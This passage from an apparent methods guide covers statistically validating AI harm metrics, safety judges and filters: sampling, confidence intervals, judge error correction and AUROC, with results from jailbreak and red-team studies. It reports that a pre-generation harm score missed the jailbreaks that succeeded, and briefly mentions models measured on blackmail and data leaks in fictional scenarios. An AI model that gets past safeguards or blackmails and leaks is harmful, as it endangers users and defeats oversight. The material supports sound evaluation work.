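| All others | 9,500 | 100 | 1 | 95 | 95 |

The estimated harm rate is 195 in 10,000, or 1.95%, whereas the unweighted rate among the labels is 10.5%. A filter that blocked the top 500 would have a precision of 20% and an estimated true positive rate of 100/195, or 51%. A random sample of 200 would contain about four harmful completions and about ten of the top 500, and those ten would be too few to estimate the filter's precision.

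The true positive rate is much less certain than the precision because half of the estimated harm comes from a single label. One harmful completion in 100 gives a 95% interval of 0.03% to 5.4%, or about 2 to 517 harmful completions among the 9,500. The filter could therefore be catching between 16% and 98% of the harm. More labels from the top 500 would barely narrow this range, and an evaluator who labeled only flagged completions would never see the harm the filter missed.

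Large weights like this are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for harm to pregnancies. Reviewers labeled 100 of the 5,081 reports in one high-scoring group, so each label stood for 50.8 reports. Dobi and colleagues monitor the effective sample size, which falls as the weights become more unequal. A single prompt can have rare failures too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates harm probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 reweighted answers.

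Sampling high-scoring responses heavily is less useful for estimating a model's average. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared ways of allocating human labels on three collections of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. As a simple starting method, they recommend sorting the responses into bands by automatic score, labeling the same share of each band, and weighting the bands by size.

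Unequal shares sometimes did better, but they increased the error when the automatic scores were confident but human opinions varied. A method that used early labels to adjust the shares reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight preference tests. Liu and colleagues also found that more accurate averages didn't always produce a better ranking. Equal shares are therefore a sensible default for ranking models, with extra labels for high scores when testing a filter.

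### What a clean test can show

A test may find no harmful completions even if the model sometimes produces them. If a model's true harm rate is 1%, the chance that 299 independent prompts all produce harmless answers is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence therefore takes 299 clean results, and ruling out 0.1% or more takes about 2,995. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful completions on a 520-prompt test, the size of the public set AdvBench.

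Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose the evaluator thinks harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely. After 520 clean results, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%, so the test barely helps to tell the two rates apart. If the two possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower the probability of the higher rate to 7%. In either case, the evaluator can report that the harm rate on such prompts is probably below 0.57%, the 95% upper limit.

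Comparing two models takes far more data than ruling out a high harm rate for one. Kaur estimates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. This estimate is for two independent sets of results, so giving both models the same prompts should reduce the number somewhat.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but many test sets contain families of prompts that share a template or paraphrase the same request. If each family has m prompts and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ (rho), the effective number of prompts is roughly the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%.

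Evaluators should also keep the result for every response. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that counted as harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't work out from the report what share of all 1,640 responses were harmful.

### Holding out models and prompt families

A developer who tunes a metric or picks a threshold on some completions needs to test it on different ones. Splitting the completions at random isn't enough, because the same models and prompts would appear in both sets. For example, the earlier predictor, which used only each model's failure rate on each task, would do well on a random split, but it would have no failure rate to use for a new model or task.

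The developer should therefore set aside whole prompt families and whole models. A paraphrase of a development prompt doesn't count as new, and neither does a model from the same pretraining run as a development model, since such models fail on nearly the same prompts. Combining development and held-out prompts with development and held-out models gives four tests.

| | Prompt families used in development | New prompt families |
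|---|---|---|
| Models used in development | Does the result survive new samples? | Does the filter handle new kinds of request? |
| New models | Does it work on another model? | Does it work when both change? |

The bottom-right test most closely matches using a filter on the next release. Kaur recommends reporting results on held-out families alongside the standard ones. Holding out models is harder because an evaluator has few of them, but two or three from other developers can show that a threshold works only on the models used to choose it.

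### An allocation for 20 models and 2,000 labels

Suppose an evaluator has 20 models from ten developers and can pay for 2,000 human labels. The prompts come in 50 families of 20. Every model answers all 1,000 prompts twice, and the metric scores all 2,000 completions from each model. Earlier tests suggest that the models' harm rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

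| Labels | Which completions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One random completion from every model for each of the same 50 prompts, one per family | Ranking |
| 800 | 200 more from each of four models: 80 from the top-scoring tenth and 120 from the rest | Detection |
| 200 | A second person's labels for 200 of the completions above | Disagreement between people |

With 50 labels per model, each harm rate has a standard error of about 4 points. Even a metric that matched the true harm rates perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.88 with the measured ones. Using the 800 detection labels for ranking as well would give 90 labels per model, but this would raise the correlation only to about 0.93, and the evaluator would still have only 20 models.

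The same 800 labels are much more useful for detection. Suppose the top-scoring tenth of each model's completions contains half of its 200 harmful ones. Each of the four models has 250 labels, including its ranking labels, and these would cover about 52 harmful completions, compared with about 25 for 250 random labels.

To correct for the uneven sampling, the evaluator weights each label by the size of its band divided by the number of labels in that band. About 85 labels fall in the top 200, so each has a weight of 2.4, and about 165 fall in the other 1,800, so each has a weight of 10.9. For a filter that blocks the top tenth, the estimated true positive rate would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points on each model.

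The four models should come from different developers. The evaluator can choose the threshold using two of them and 25 of the prompt families, then test it on the other two models and the other 25 families. If the labels are spread evenly over the families, the test will include about 26 harmful completions from each new model. That is enough to detect a filter that fails badly on new models, but not enough to distinguish a true positive rate of 50% from one of 60%.

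## Test the claim that the metric ranks models

Suppose an evaluator averages a metric's scores for each model and correlates those averages with the models' measured harm rates. The sample size of that correlation is the number of models, so adding prompts makes each model's data point more precise but doesn't increase the sample size.

In Wang and Han's comparison of agent-safety benchmarks, the choice of test questions was a minor source of error. Even the least precise model score on each benchmark had a standard error of only 13% to 25% of the spread between models. But the correlations between benchmarks still changed greatly when Wang and Han added models.

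### Intervals for a handful of models

Evaluators usually put an interval around a correlation with a method from the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which varies from sample to sample with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. The evaluator adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two limits back into correlations. A correlation of 0.90 corresponds to a z of 1.47. With eight models the standard error is 0.45, so the limits are 0.60 and 2.35, which convert back to correlations of 0.53 and 0.98.

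| Models | 95% interval around r = 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The two limits for eight models describe very different metrics. If scores and harm rates both follow normal distributions, a metric with a true correlation of 0.53 orders 68% of model pairs correctly and one with a true correlation of 0.98 orders 94% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

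These intervals assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer often share training data, safety training and even starting weights. Suppose there are 20 models, four from each of five developers, and models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 on both the metric and the harm rate. The variance of z is then larger by a factor of about 1 + 3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 2.5. The 20 models provide about as much information as eight independent ones, so the interval widens to the table's interval for eight models.

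An evaluator can allow for this by resampling developers instead of models: draw developers at random with replacement, keep all the models from each one drawn, recalculate the correlation, and repeat many times. For the rank correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, Fisher's formula gives an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 if the 19 models are treated as independent. Wang and Han resampled the eight developers and got 0.17 to 0.97. That interval is also rough because eight developers are few to resample.

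### A trade-off that vanished

Wang and Han nearly drew a false conclusion from too few models. In R-Judge, one of their benchmarks, a model reads stored records of agents at work and judges whether each record is unsafe. They compared each model's safety on AgentHarm with the share of harmless records it correctly judged safe. Across the first seven models, the rank correlation was −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognizing harmless behavior were also more willing to carry out harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

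Wang and Han drew random sets of seven from the 18 models to see how easily a sample that small could give a misleading correlation. A quarter of the sets had an absolute correlation of at least 0.5, and two unrelated scores would produce correlations that large about as often. The result for all 18 models isn't settled either, because the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when they left out one developer at a time.

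A correlation near zero from a few models is also weak evidence that a metric fails. A study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. An evaluator who finds no significant correlation in a study of that size should report the confidence interval and leave the question open.

### Splitting a safety score into its parts

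Adding models doesn't help if a score averages tests of different things. For example, *SSP-Bench* reports a near-zero correlation between a leaderboard's average of nine fixed tests and its own dynamic test, which generates new prompts (Kendall's tau −0.016, 95% interval −0.39 to +0.36). Splitting the nine tests into two groups gave a different result.

| Fixed tests in the average | Kendall's tau with the dynamic test |
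|---|---|
| All nine | −0.016 |
| Seven that check whether the model refuses harmful requests | 0.670 |
| Two that check whether its output contains harmful language | −0.121 |

The refusal tests ranked the models fairly well, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.84. The two content tests did not. Their correlation was negative, but that could easily be due to chance.

Two tests can cancel out the other seven because a test's influence on a ranking depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight in the average. The Qwen 3.5 models scored about 42% on one of the content tests, which by itself lowers a nine-test average by about six points. That is more than the gap between first and twelfth place on the leaderboard.

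*SSP-Bench* attributes these low scores to the Qwen models' frequent refusals, which leave little text for a content classifier to flag. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because text with nothing to flag should pass a content test.

The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on the Qwen 3.5 family. Its five models rank in the bottom five on the leaderboard but third to seventh on the dynamic test. In the published scores, tau is about −0.10 for all 24 models and +0.26 without the Qwen models. The paper's figure of −0.016 appears to come from 20 of the 24. In a subset of ten models that happened to include no Qwen models, the same nine-test average had a tau of +0.47.

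The split still makes sense because the dynamic test measures refusal, so there was little reason to expect content tests to agree with it. *SSP-Bench* found a similar mixture in HELM Safety, another leaderboard. XSTest, one of the tests in HELM Safety, penalizes models for refusing harmless requests, so it had a tau of −0.51 with the dynamic test across ten models.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) likewise concludes that eight safety benchmarks are not interchangeable measures of one property, and it asks evaluators to justify the weights in any average. Someone validating a composite metric should therefore correlate each component with the red-team results separately. They should also choose the groups of components before looking at the correlations, since some way of splitting nine tests will look good by chance.

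### A wide spread of models

A metric can easily achieve a high correlation when the models differ enormously. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that outliers can inflate a Pearson correlation without limit. If nine models have average scores unrelated to their harm rates, adding a terrible model that lies ten standard deviations above their average on both measures gives a Pearson correlation of 0.91 across the ten. The Spearman correlation is only 0.27, because it uses ranks, and the terrible model counts only as the worst of ten, however bad it is.

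Using ranks doesn't stop clusters of models from inflating the correlation. In one summarization data set, Deutsch and colleagues found that the systems fell into groups of low, medium and high quality. Any pair from different groups was easy to rank, which raised the correlation of every reasonable metric.

An evaluator can estimate how much a correlation would fall among more similar models. Suppose their scores are spread only u times as widely as those in the validation study. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among them is

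r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.57 when the spread among the models is a third as wide. A more direct check is to count how many pairs of models the metric puts in the right order, separately for close and distant pairs.

### General capability

A metric can also agree with red-team results because both depend on how capable the models are. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested dozens of models on safety benchmarks and compared the results with a capability score based on general benchmarks. In their summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they report that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing.

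A partial correlation estimates what remains after adjusting for capability. If x is the metric's average score, y the red-team result and c capability, it is

(r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²) × (1 − r_yc²))

Suppose the metric correlates at 0.60 with the red-team results, while capability correlates at −0.80 with the metric and −0.70 with the red-team results. The partial correlation, controlling for capability, is 0.04 / 0.43, or 0.09. The metric might still rank a varied set of models usefully, but a general knowledge test would rank them better. The metric would be of little use for choosing between two equally capable models.

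Capability can also make a model look less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may be why the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored best on it among the 18 models Wang and Han compared.

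Wang and Han tested how their knowledge score, based on MMLU and GPQA, correlates with several outcomes. A positive correlation means that models with higher scores did better or behaved more safely.

| Outcome | Original models | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Success at ordinary agent tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not retested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
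| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The relation between capability and safety therefore varies, so an evaluator has to measure it for the models and the harm in question. The choice of capability test also matters. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge rather than skill with tools, so adjusting for them may not remove all of the effect of capability.

The developer may be a stronger confounder than capability. After Wang and Han adjusted for the knowledge score, differences between developers accounted for roughly 57% of the variation in the models' ranks on jailbreak resistance. Each developer contributed only a few models, so the figure is uncertain. If a metric mostly measures one developer's style, it could rank models from many developers well but fail to rank that developer's own models. An evaluator with several models from each developer can test this by calculating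 the correlation separately for each developer's models.

### Judges that share errors

If one judge supplies both the metric and the red-team verdicts, its mistakes alone can create a correlation between them. Suppose every model has the same low harm rate, but the judge's false positive rate varies across models with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If chance adds a standard deviation of 1 point to each measurement, the metric and the red-team results will have a correlation of about 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.90.

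Using another developer's judge for one of the measurements helps less than you might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even after accounting for company.

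These shared errors distorted measured accuracy when Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge and graded the others against its answers. The judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Stronger models lost credit when they answered correctly and the judge did not. The test used exam questions, so the effect on harm labels could be larger or smaller.

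In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), human labelers found ten harmful responses that the safety judge under study had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them, the same one, and GPT-4o mini caught none. A second judge was much more useful when the original judge was unsure. In those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful responses. Ten responses is a small sample, but the result suggests that a second judge is a poor check on the first one's confident mistakes.

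Two judges can also produce similar rankings while differing widely in how much harm they find. When *SSP-Bench* replaced its judge with LlamaGuard 4, the new model rankings had a tau of 0.87 with the original ones, but the share of Llama 3.3 70B's responses judged safe rose from 26% to 86%.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude to judge five models from other developers, had GPT-4o rescore 250 of the responses, and had a person label 185 without seeing Claude's verdicts. Claude and the person agreed well on which responses were unsafe, with a kappa of 0.86. But the person labeled only about 37 responses per model, too few to show whether Claude's error rates differed between models.

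### Judge errors that differ by model

A judge's consistency across models matters more for ranking than its accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) graded nine models' answers to trivia questions. One judge was a program that accepts any answer containing a listed correct answer. Its chance-corrected agreement with people on single answers was only 0.64, but its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. The set was also easy to rank, because the models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo.

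The flag-rate equation showed that a yes-or-no judge with the same error rates on every model ranks the models correctly, given enough data. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a correct ranking is no longer guaranteed when the judge chooses among three or more grades.

Suppose a judge grades harm as 1 (none), 2 (mild) or 3 (severe). It always grades harmless and severe answers correctly, but it gives mild ones a 3 four times out of five. Model A writes only mild answers, so its true average is 2.0 and its judged average is 2.8. Model B's answers are 40% harmless and 60% severe, so both of its averages are 2.2. The judge therefore ranks B as less harmful than A when B is actually more harmful, even though its error rates at each level of harm are the same for both models. An evaluator can avoid this by converting the grades to yes or no at a fixed cutoff, but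 that discards information about severity.

To test whether a yes-or-no judge is consistent across models, the evaluator needs its true and false positive rates for each one. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these rates whenever a study compares attack success rates. The false positive rate is fairly practical to check because most completions are harmless. In the earlier example, where a good detector ranked two models wrongly, the false positive rates were 4% and 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the evaluator would need to label about 420 harmless completions from each model. The true positive rate is harder to check because it requires harmful completions, which are less common.

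### Correcting a measured harm rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can work back from the flag rate to the harm rate. Solving the flag-rate equation for the harm rate gives

harm rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to infer how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges.

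Suppose a judge flags 12% of a model's completions, with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10. The estimated harm rate is 0.02 / 0.50, or 4%. If the false positive rate is really 0.11, the estimate falls by half, to 0.01 / 0.49, or about 2%. An error in the true positive rate matters less here, since a rate of 0.50 instead of 0.60 would raise the estimate only to 5%.

The false positive rate is rarely known to within a percentage point. If it comes from 200 harmless completions, its standard error is 2.1 points. That alone gives the corrected harm rate a standard error of about 4 points, as large as the estimate. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to 1 point would take more than 3,000 completions labeled harmless.

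Correcting every model's flag rate with the same error rates can't repair a ranking, because subtracting the same number from each rate and dividing by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Each model needs its own error rates. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 5.8% of model A's completions and 3.8% of model B's, although B was more harmful. Correcting each model with its own rates gives the true harm rates of 2% for A and 3% for B. Using A's rates for both would give B an impossible harm rate of −0.2%.

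Fiedler's exam-marking study illustrates this with real data. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the better of the two judges. Differences are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
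| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates made both comparisons worse than leaving them uncorrected. This happened in mathematics even though the judge seemed about equally good on the two models, so failing to find a difference in a judge's quality is not enough to justify sharing error rates. Separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval in biology was too wide to be useful.

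### Prediction-powered inference

The last method in the table starts from human labels and uses the judge only to make them more precise. People label a random subset of one model's completions, and the judge labels the subset and all the rest. The estimate is

harm rate in the subset + λ × (flag rate outside the subset − flag rate in the subset)

where λ (lambda) determines how much the judge counts. Suppose people find that 5% of 400 completions are harmful. The judge flags 13% of those 400 but only 12% of the others. The subset probably contains slightly more harm than usual, so the method lowers the estimate, to 4% if λ is 1.

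The original method sets λ to 1, and a refinement called PPI++ chooses the value that minimizes the standard error. For the judge with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10, the best λ at a harm rate of 4% is about 0.18. The standard error is about 1.0 point without the judge, 0.9 with the judge at the best λ, and about 1.6 with λ set to 1. With a much better judge, which catches 90% of harmful completions and flags 1% of harmless ones, 400 human labels would give about the same precision as 1,200 without a judge.

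A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the subset is random. Rogan-Gladen estimates become unstable with a poor judge because the formula divides by a number close to zero. Prediction-powered inference requires separate human labels for each model. Even with those labels, its estimate for biology had the right direction but was almost three times the true difference, and when Fiedler doubled the number of labels, the interval no longer included the true value.

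In the plan for 20 models and 2,000 labels, the 50 random labels per model limited even a perfect metric to a correlation of about 0.88. If the evaluator also ran a judge whose verdicts correlated at 0.77 with human labels, prediction-powered inference would raise that limit to about 0.95. Fifty labels are too few to choose a separate λ for each model, but the evaluator can choose one shared value using data from all the models.

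## Test the claim that the metric finds harmful completions

The evaluator labels individual completions and measures how well the scores separate harmful ones from harmless ones, first within each model and then within each prompt. The evaluator then sets a threshold with a tolerable false positive rate and reports the true positive rate at that threshold and the precision at the harm rate expected in use.

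### AUROC within models and within prompts

The margin of error for a model's AUROC depends mostly on how many of its labeled completions are harmful. With 50 harmful and 200 harmless completions, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04. With only 10 harmful completions, it rises to about 0.085, which gives a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.97. If the evaluator labeled a larger share of the high-scoring completions than of the low-scoring ones, each harmful–harmless pair needs a weight equal to the product of its two completions' weights.

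The within-prompt AUROC compares only answers that one model gave to the same prompt. Prompts whose answers all have the same label drop out because they contain no harmful–harmless pairs. In Larsen's data, that would leave about 160 to 245 of the 876 prompts, depending on the model. A prompt with one harmful answer in 20 provides 19 pairs and a prompt with ten provides 100, so counting all pairs equally gives evenly split prompts the most influence. The evaluator can instead average the AUROCs of the individual prompts to give each prompt equal weight. With either method, the evaluator should resample whole prompts to get a confidence interval.

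Pooling can change which metric looks best. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected 720 answers to harmful prompts, 60 from each of 12 model-attack combinations. It measured how strongly the model favored words typical of compliance over words typical of refusal at each step, then tested how well several summaries of this margin predicted whether the attack succeeded.

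| Score | Pooled AUROC | Average within the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the first word | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Average margin over the first five steps | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Average margin over the whole answer | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| First step at which refusal words lead | 0.784 | 0.679 |

The score with the highest pooled AUROC has the lowest average AUROC within combinations, at 0.679. Its results ranged from 0.519, close to guessing, to 0.987, which is based on only five successful attacks. The average is probably too high, because Park and colleagues oriented the scores separately for each combination, which hides any reversals. The model answered each prompt only once in each combination, so these data can't provide an AUROC within prompts.

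### Setting the threshold

An AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a product can use only thresholds that produce few false alarms. The table shows what different AUROCs imply if the scores for harmful and harmless completions both follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| AUROC | True positive rate at 5% false positives | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
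| 0.90 | 57% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 58% |
| 0.9996 | 99.9% | 95% |

Even a metric with an AUROC of 0.95 would miss more than three-quarters of harmful completions at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The evaluator should therefore report the true positive rate at the threshold the product will use.

To set the threshold, the evaluator sorts the scores of harmless completions and picks the value that only a tolerable share of them exceed. A low false-positive rate requires a large sample. If the target is 0.1%, only ten of 10,000 harmless completions will score above the threshold, so the rate in use could easily differ from the target by a third.

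This step can be done without labels if almost all traffic is harmless, because the share of ordinary traffic that the filter flags is close to its false positive rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for two of Anthropic's safety systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. The two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

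The harmless completions must also resemble those the filter will check. Park and colleagues tested a rule that stops an answer if refusal words have not taken the lead within five steps. It never stopped an answer to a plainly worded benign question, but it stopped 46% of answers when they put benign questions into the same format as the attacks.

### Precision when harm is rare

Consider a filter with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.001, in a product where one completion in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million completions, 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 95 / 1,095, or 8.7%. In general, if h is the harm rate,

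precision = TPR × h / (TPR × h + FPR × (1 − h))

| Harm rate | Precision of the same filter |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

Many test sets contain about as many harmful completions as harmless ones, as in the top row. A metric with 99.9% precision on such a set can have 8.7% precision in the product, so the evaluator should calculate precision from the two error rates and the product's harm rate.

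Raising the true positive rate would barely improve this filter's precision. Even with a true positive rate of 1, its precision at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would be only 9.1%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise precision to 16%, and reaching 50% would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,500.

Whether 8.7% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged completions. Human reviewers would read between 11 and 12 flagged completions for each harmful one they found, which may be worthwhile if the harm is serious. If the product blocks flagged completions automatically, users lose one harmless answer in 1,000 and may hardly notice.

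Harm rates this low are realistic. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations and labeled the results automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy and 70 in 100,000 its policy on sexual content. At those rates, the filter above would have a precision of about 8% for harassment and 40% for sexual content.

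OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors. Fewer than one false label per 10,000 harmless answers could account for the whole harassment forecast, so the true rate could be well below the forecast. People therefore need to check the harm rate before an evaluator uses it to calculate precision.

### Scores read before generation

A score computed before generation uses only the request and the model's internal state after processing it, so at best it can predict that the model is likely to produce something harmful. Checking whether the model did so is possible with a score computed from the completion. Developers often validate pre-generation scores by testing whether they separate harmful requests from benign ones, but this doesn't test whether the scores identify harmful completions, because a model that refuses a harmful request produces a harmless completion.

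In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score that passes this validation also predicts which requests succeed. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests and prepared a plain version of each and a version reworded as a jailbreak. They computed the score from attention patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B as it read each request, and had trained the score on other prompts to recognize harmful ones. They then generated the model's answers and labeled them with Llama Guard 3, an automatic safety judge.

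| Version | Harmful requests that succeeded | AUROC, harmful against benign requests | AUROC, successes against failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 of 100 | 0.936 | 0.128 |
| Reworded | 27 of 100 | 0.803 | 0.220 |

The score separated harmful requests from benign ones well, especially when the harmful requests were worded plainly. But among the 100 reworded harmful requests, the 27 that succeeded tended to score lower than the 73 that failed. A success scored higher than a failure in only 22% of pairs, with a 95% interval from 11% to 34%. This is about as bad as the invented danger-word score, which had an AUROC of 0.24 within each model.

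Luo and colleagues then set thresholds on benign prompts and used the score as a filter on the reworded harmful requests.

| Intended false positive rate | Achieved | Successes stopped | Failures stopped | Success rate among requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 31 of 73 (42.5%) | 35% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 59 of 73 (80.8%) | 58% |

Without a filter, 27% of these requests succeeded. At the 5% setting, the filter reduces this to 23%, and it stops the requests that would succeed 2.6 times as often as it stops benign requests. But it mostly blocks requests that the model would have refused anyway.

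One possible explanation is that the model refuses when it detects that a request is harmful, and the score is high for the same requests. The successful requests would then be those whose harm the model did not detect. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that rewording may weaken the internal features that the score relies on and separately change what makes the model comply.

The model's internal features contained the information needed to predict success. Luo and colleagues trained a new readout on the same features, using the outcomes as labels, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the reworded harmful requests. They kept all versions of a request together in either the training or the test data, so the readout could not rely on memorizing requests. It reached 0.875 on styles of rewording that were absent from its training data, but only 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreak prompts.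 The original score therefore failed largely because its developers had trained it on the wrong label.

Some of the reversal came from differences between the five styles of rewording. Comparing requests only with others in the same style raised the original score's AUROC from 0.220 to 0.333, which is still clearly below 0.5.

The result was less clear on other models. Scores built in the same way had an AUROC of 0.078 on Qwen, where only ten requests succeeded, and 0.470 on Mistral, which complied with most harmful requests even in their plain form. Across 23 combinations of score, model and attack, none had an AUROC clearly above 0.5. However, all the combinations drew on the same 200 requests, and Luo and colleagues estimate that they are equivalent to only about 2.5 independent tests.

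A filter that reads only requests won't necessarily show a reversal. Llama Guard also separated harmful from benign requests well, but its AUROC for success was 0.507, which is about chance. A developer considering such a filter should test it against real outcomes from the model it will protect.

### When people label only the flagged completions

Evaluators can save a lot of money by having people label only the completions that an automatic judge has flagged, but this biases the results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is the clearest case, because the StrongREJECT judge had flagged all 6,642 responses that people labeled. The researchers tested four other judges on a balanced subset and found that they did little better than guessing. One of them, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on responses from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack, so moving its threshold would not have helped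 much.

A useful judge can look worthless if the test leaves out the unflagged responses, most of which would have been obvious refusals. The table below uses invented numbers to show how a new judge might perform on 10,000 completions that an older judge has already screened.

| Completions | Number | Flagged by the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged by the older judge | 800 | 480 |
| Harmful, missed by the older judge | 200 | 60 |
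| Harmless, flagged by the older judge | 900 | 450 |
| Harmless, passed by the older judge | 8,100 | 81 |

If people label only the completions that the older judge flagged, the new judge appears to have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 50%, which is barely better than guessing. Over all 10,000 completions, the rates are 54% and 5.9%. Partial labeling inflates the false positive rate more than eightfold. It also slightly inflates the true positive rate, because harm that the older judge missed tends to be hard for the new judge to detect too.

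The near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore suggest only that a second judge usually can't tell another judge's correct flags from its false alarms. That is a problem for red-team studies that rely on automatic verdicts, but the results don't show how the judges would perform on all completions. Labeling a few hundred random unflagged responses would have given a fair idea of the judges' false positive rates, although measuring how much harm they miss would have required many more.

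Labeling just some of the responses also gives only a minimum for the amount of harm. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) sent 225 adversarial requests each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and one person read the responses that an automatic judge had scored as successful. That person confirmed 103 of 137 for GPT-4o (75% precision) and none of 90 for Claude (zero precision). The two models had different judges, which may account for some of the gap. Nobody read the other 88 responses from GPT-4o or the other 135 from Claude, so the counts exclude any harmful ones among them.

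Riegler and colleagues also had automatic graders apply a published rubric to the responses. The two graders that scored every response rated 43% to 44% of GPT-4o's responses as harmful and 5% to 12% of Claude's. Claude's figures are above zero at least partly because the rubric gives credit for partial compliance, while the human reader counted only concrete, usable steps.

### Rates for a deployed classifier

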